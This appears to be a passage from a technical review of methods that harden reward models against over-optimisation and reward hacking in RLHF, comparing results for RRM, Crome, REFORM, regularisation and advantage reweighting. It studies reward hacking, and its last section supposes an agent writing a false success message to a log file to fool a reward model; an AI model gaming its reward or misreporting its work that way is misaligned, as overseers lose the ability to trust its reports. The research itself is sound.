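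DPO also limits what this experiment can show about reward hacking. The reward model labelled only the starting policy's answers, so training couldn't keep finding new errors in the reward model as the policy changed. Over-optimisation can still occur with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines the problem in DPO and related methods.

### Best-of-n as a milder test

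Best-of-n also scores only answers the starting policy writes. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a flaw that earns an undeserved bonus of 1 point. A best-of-64 draw has only a 0.6% chance of including such an answer. Reinforcement learning with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^10 at the theoretical optimum, so the flaw would appear in 69% of answers. A reward model can therefore work well in best-of-64 and still fail in long reinforcement learning.

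RRM's advantage grew as the number of answers increased from 8 to 64. The length-controlled win rate rose from 36.9% to 40.5% with the ordinary reward model and from 47.7% to 62.8% with RRM. Over-optimisation would have made RRM's win rate level off or fall, and there is no sign of either up to 64 answers.

Excluding ties, Crome won about two-thirds of its comparisons with an ordinary reward model, regardless of how many answers the two models chose from. As a share of all comparisons, its wins rose from 28% with 4 answers to 45% with 32, and its losses rose from 14% to 22%. Ties became rarer, presumably because the two models picked the same answer less often when they had more to choose from.

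Crome beat RRM by almost the same margin as it beat the ordinary reward model, which suggests that RRM selected answers no better than that model did. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Liu and colleagues. If GPT-4 preferred longer answers, as AI judges often do, that might have hidden a benefit from RRM choosing shorter ones. Crome also did better on GSM8K, where answers can be checked without an AI judge, and on a safety test, where it selected fewer harmful answers without selecting many more refusals of harmless requests. These results are harder to explain by Crome and the judge favoring the same style.

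The paraphrase penalty's largest win rate, 59%, doesn't seem to depend on length either. Among pairs whose answers differed by no more than three tokens, its win rates were 58%, 57% and 52% in three settings. But each figure comes from only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the 52% could easily be chance. The same model also judged the comparisons and wrote the paraphrases used in training, so a different judge would make the result more convincing.

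REFORM's tests included reinforcement learning, but the training stopped too early to show whether REFORM delays a decline. Gemini rated the answers from REFORM's policies as slightly less harmful, and the variety of those answers changed little. However, Gemini would also rate a needless refusal, like the one in the shampoo example, as low in harm.

### Alternatives that need no adversarial data

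*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, by Hong, Lee and six others, changes the loss instead of the data. A reward model's score is the product of a weight vector w and the network's internal representation h of the answer:

r = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos(angle between w and h).

In experiments by Hong's team, the length of w stayed close to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the reward gap between two answers grows, so training widened the gap partly by pushing the answers' representations further apart. The lengths of the representations became more spread out, and a few were very large. The team consider this spread the main cause of over-optimisation.

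Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds this penalty to the loss:

λ × (average score of all answers in the batch)².

The penalty leaves the gap within a pair alone, because raising the chosen answer's score by 1 and lowering the rejected one's by 1 doesn't change the average. With random batches of B pairs, the square has an expected value of

(overall average score)² + Var(average score of a pair) / B.

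It therefore discourages the reward model from scoring both answers to one prompt very high and both answers to another very low. The Bradley–Terry loss does not determine this shift between prompts. Shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt equally has no effect on best-of-n, or on reinforcement learning that compares answers to the same prompt, so any benefit to the policy must come indirectly, through representations that generalise better. In their measurements, the lengths of the representations varied less and became more consistent between familiar and unfamiliar answers.

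Hong's team used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against 3-billion-parameter reward models. The penalty aligned the policy more closely with the gold reward than the plain loss did. They then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the Skywork preference collection, where the penalty improved accuracy on difficult preference tasks by more than 5%. A policy trained with the resulting reward model wrote answers that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

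Like RRM, this method produced shorter answers that an AI judge preferred, but it needed no added pairs. These separate experiments don't show which method is better, and developers could use both.

A second alternative leaves the reward model unchanged and alters how the policy learns from it. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the advantage, here an answer's score minus the average score of all the answers sampled for the same prompt. Its sign determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, so an error that flips the sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction. For each answer, they calculate the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would flip the sign:

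Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − average h for the prompt‖.

They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is set from the values of Δ in the current batch. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the distance between h and the average is 2. An answer with an advantage of 1 has a Δ of 0.5 and keeps 80% of its weight. One with an advantage of 0.3 has a Δ of 0.15 and keeps 33%. If Δ is smaller than ε, the weight becomes negative and the update reverses.

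In gold-reward tests on summarisation and general instructions, this method had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of an ensemble and other methods for limiting over-optimisation. It should work best when the reward model has only a very weak preference. A strong superficial cue can produce a large advantage that is hard to flip, which the method would then treat as reliable. Adversarial training is better suited to such cues, provided that a person or an attacker finds them.

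### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts policy quality

Judging by the hardened reward models, accuracy on ordinary preference pairs appears to be an unreliable guide to policy quality, so developers may need to train a policy before they can choose a reward model. The table compares each hardened model with its ordinary counterpart.

| Reward model | Performance on ordinary pairs | Policy |
|---|---|---|
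| Paraphrase penalty | 1.7 to 5.7 points less accurate, depending on the category | Better answers |
| REFORM | 0.6 and 1.7 points less accurate on two datasets | Slightly less harmful answers |
| Strong combined training | Higher loss on held-out pairs | Better answers, less drift |
| Adv-RM | 0.7 points more accurate | Later decline |
| RRM | 3.5 points more accurate | Better answers |
| Crome | 6 to 7 points more accurate | Better answers |

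The first three reward models were less accurate on ordinary pairs but produced better policies. Adv-RM's accuracy hardly changed, but it had a large effect on training stability. All of these methods were published, and researchers are less likely to publish a method that makes policies worse. The table therefore shows that a reward model can lose some accuracy and still be better for training, but it doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant.

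Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for the opposite view. Reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs tended to produce similar gold rewards in best-of-1,000 sampling, whether they reached that loss through size or more data. But those models had all trained on the same kind of pair. Hardening changes that, and can help a reward model score unusual answers more accurately when the held-out set doesn't contain such answers.

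A measure of one specific cue can also mislead developers. One correction almost eliminated the overall correlation between score and length, but it made best-of-n selection worse in two of the tests that Lamparth and colleagues ran on AlpacaEval prompts.

Accuracy on the policy's own answers should be a better guide, since these are the answers the reward model has to score in training. Ono and colleagues tracked this accuracy in the gold-reward setting and found that their method improved it during policy training, even though the reward model didn't change. The method must have kept the policy closer to answers that the reward model could score accurately. Without a gold reward, developers would have to collect new human comparisons at several points in training, because the policy changes. Even a few hundred at each point would give an estimate for the current policy.

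### Larger policies, longer conversations and agents

The policies in the main table have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the experiments train or select them on individual answers. None of these studies trains a frontier-scale policy against a hardened reward model, or trains any policy against one on long conversations or tool-use tasks.

The second turn of MT-Bench is the closest these results come to a longer conversation. Liu and colleagues' ordinary policy scored 6.33 on it, compared with 7.87 for RRM's policy and 8.13 for ODIN's. But the policies were tested after training and with only one follow-up question, so the scores don't show how reliable a reward model remains when a policy optimises its behaviour over many turns.

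Gao and colleagues found some evidence that a larger policy won't necessarily over-optimise sooner, but they compared only two policy sizes, the larger with 6 billion parameters. When the policy is an agent, the reward model may have to read files, web pages and tool outputs as well as a final answer, and the agent can influence much of that text. Training the reward model on altered answers doesn't cover an agent that writes a false success message to a log file. To test whether an agent learns to mislead a hardened reward model in this way, researchers would have to train the agent against that model and check the actual state of the agent's files and programs after each task.
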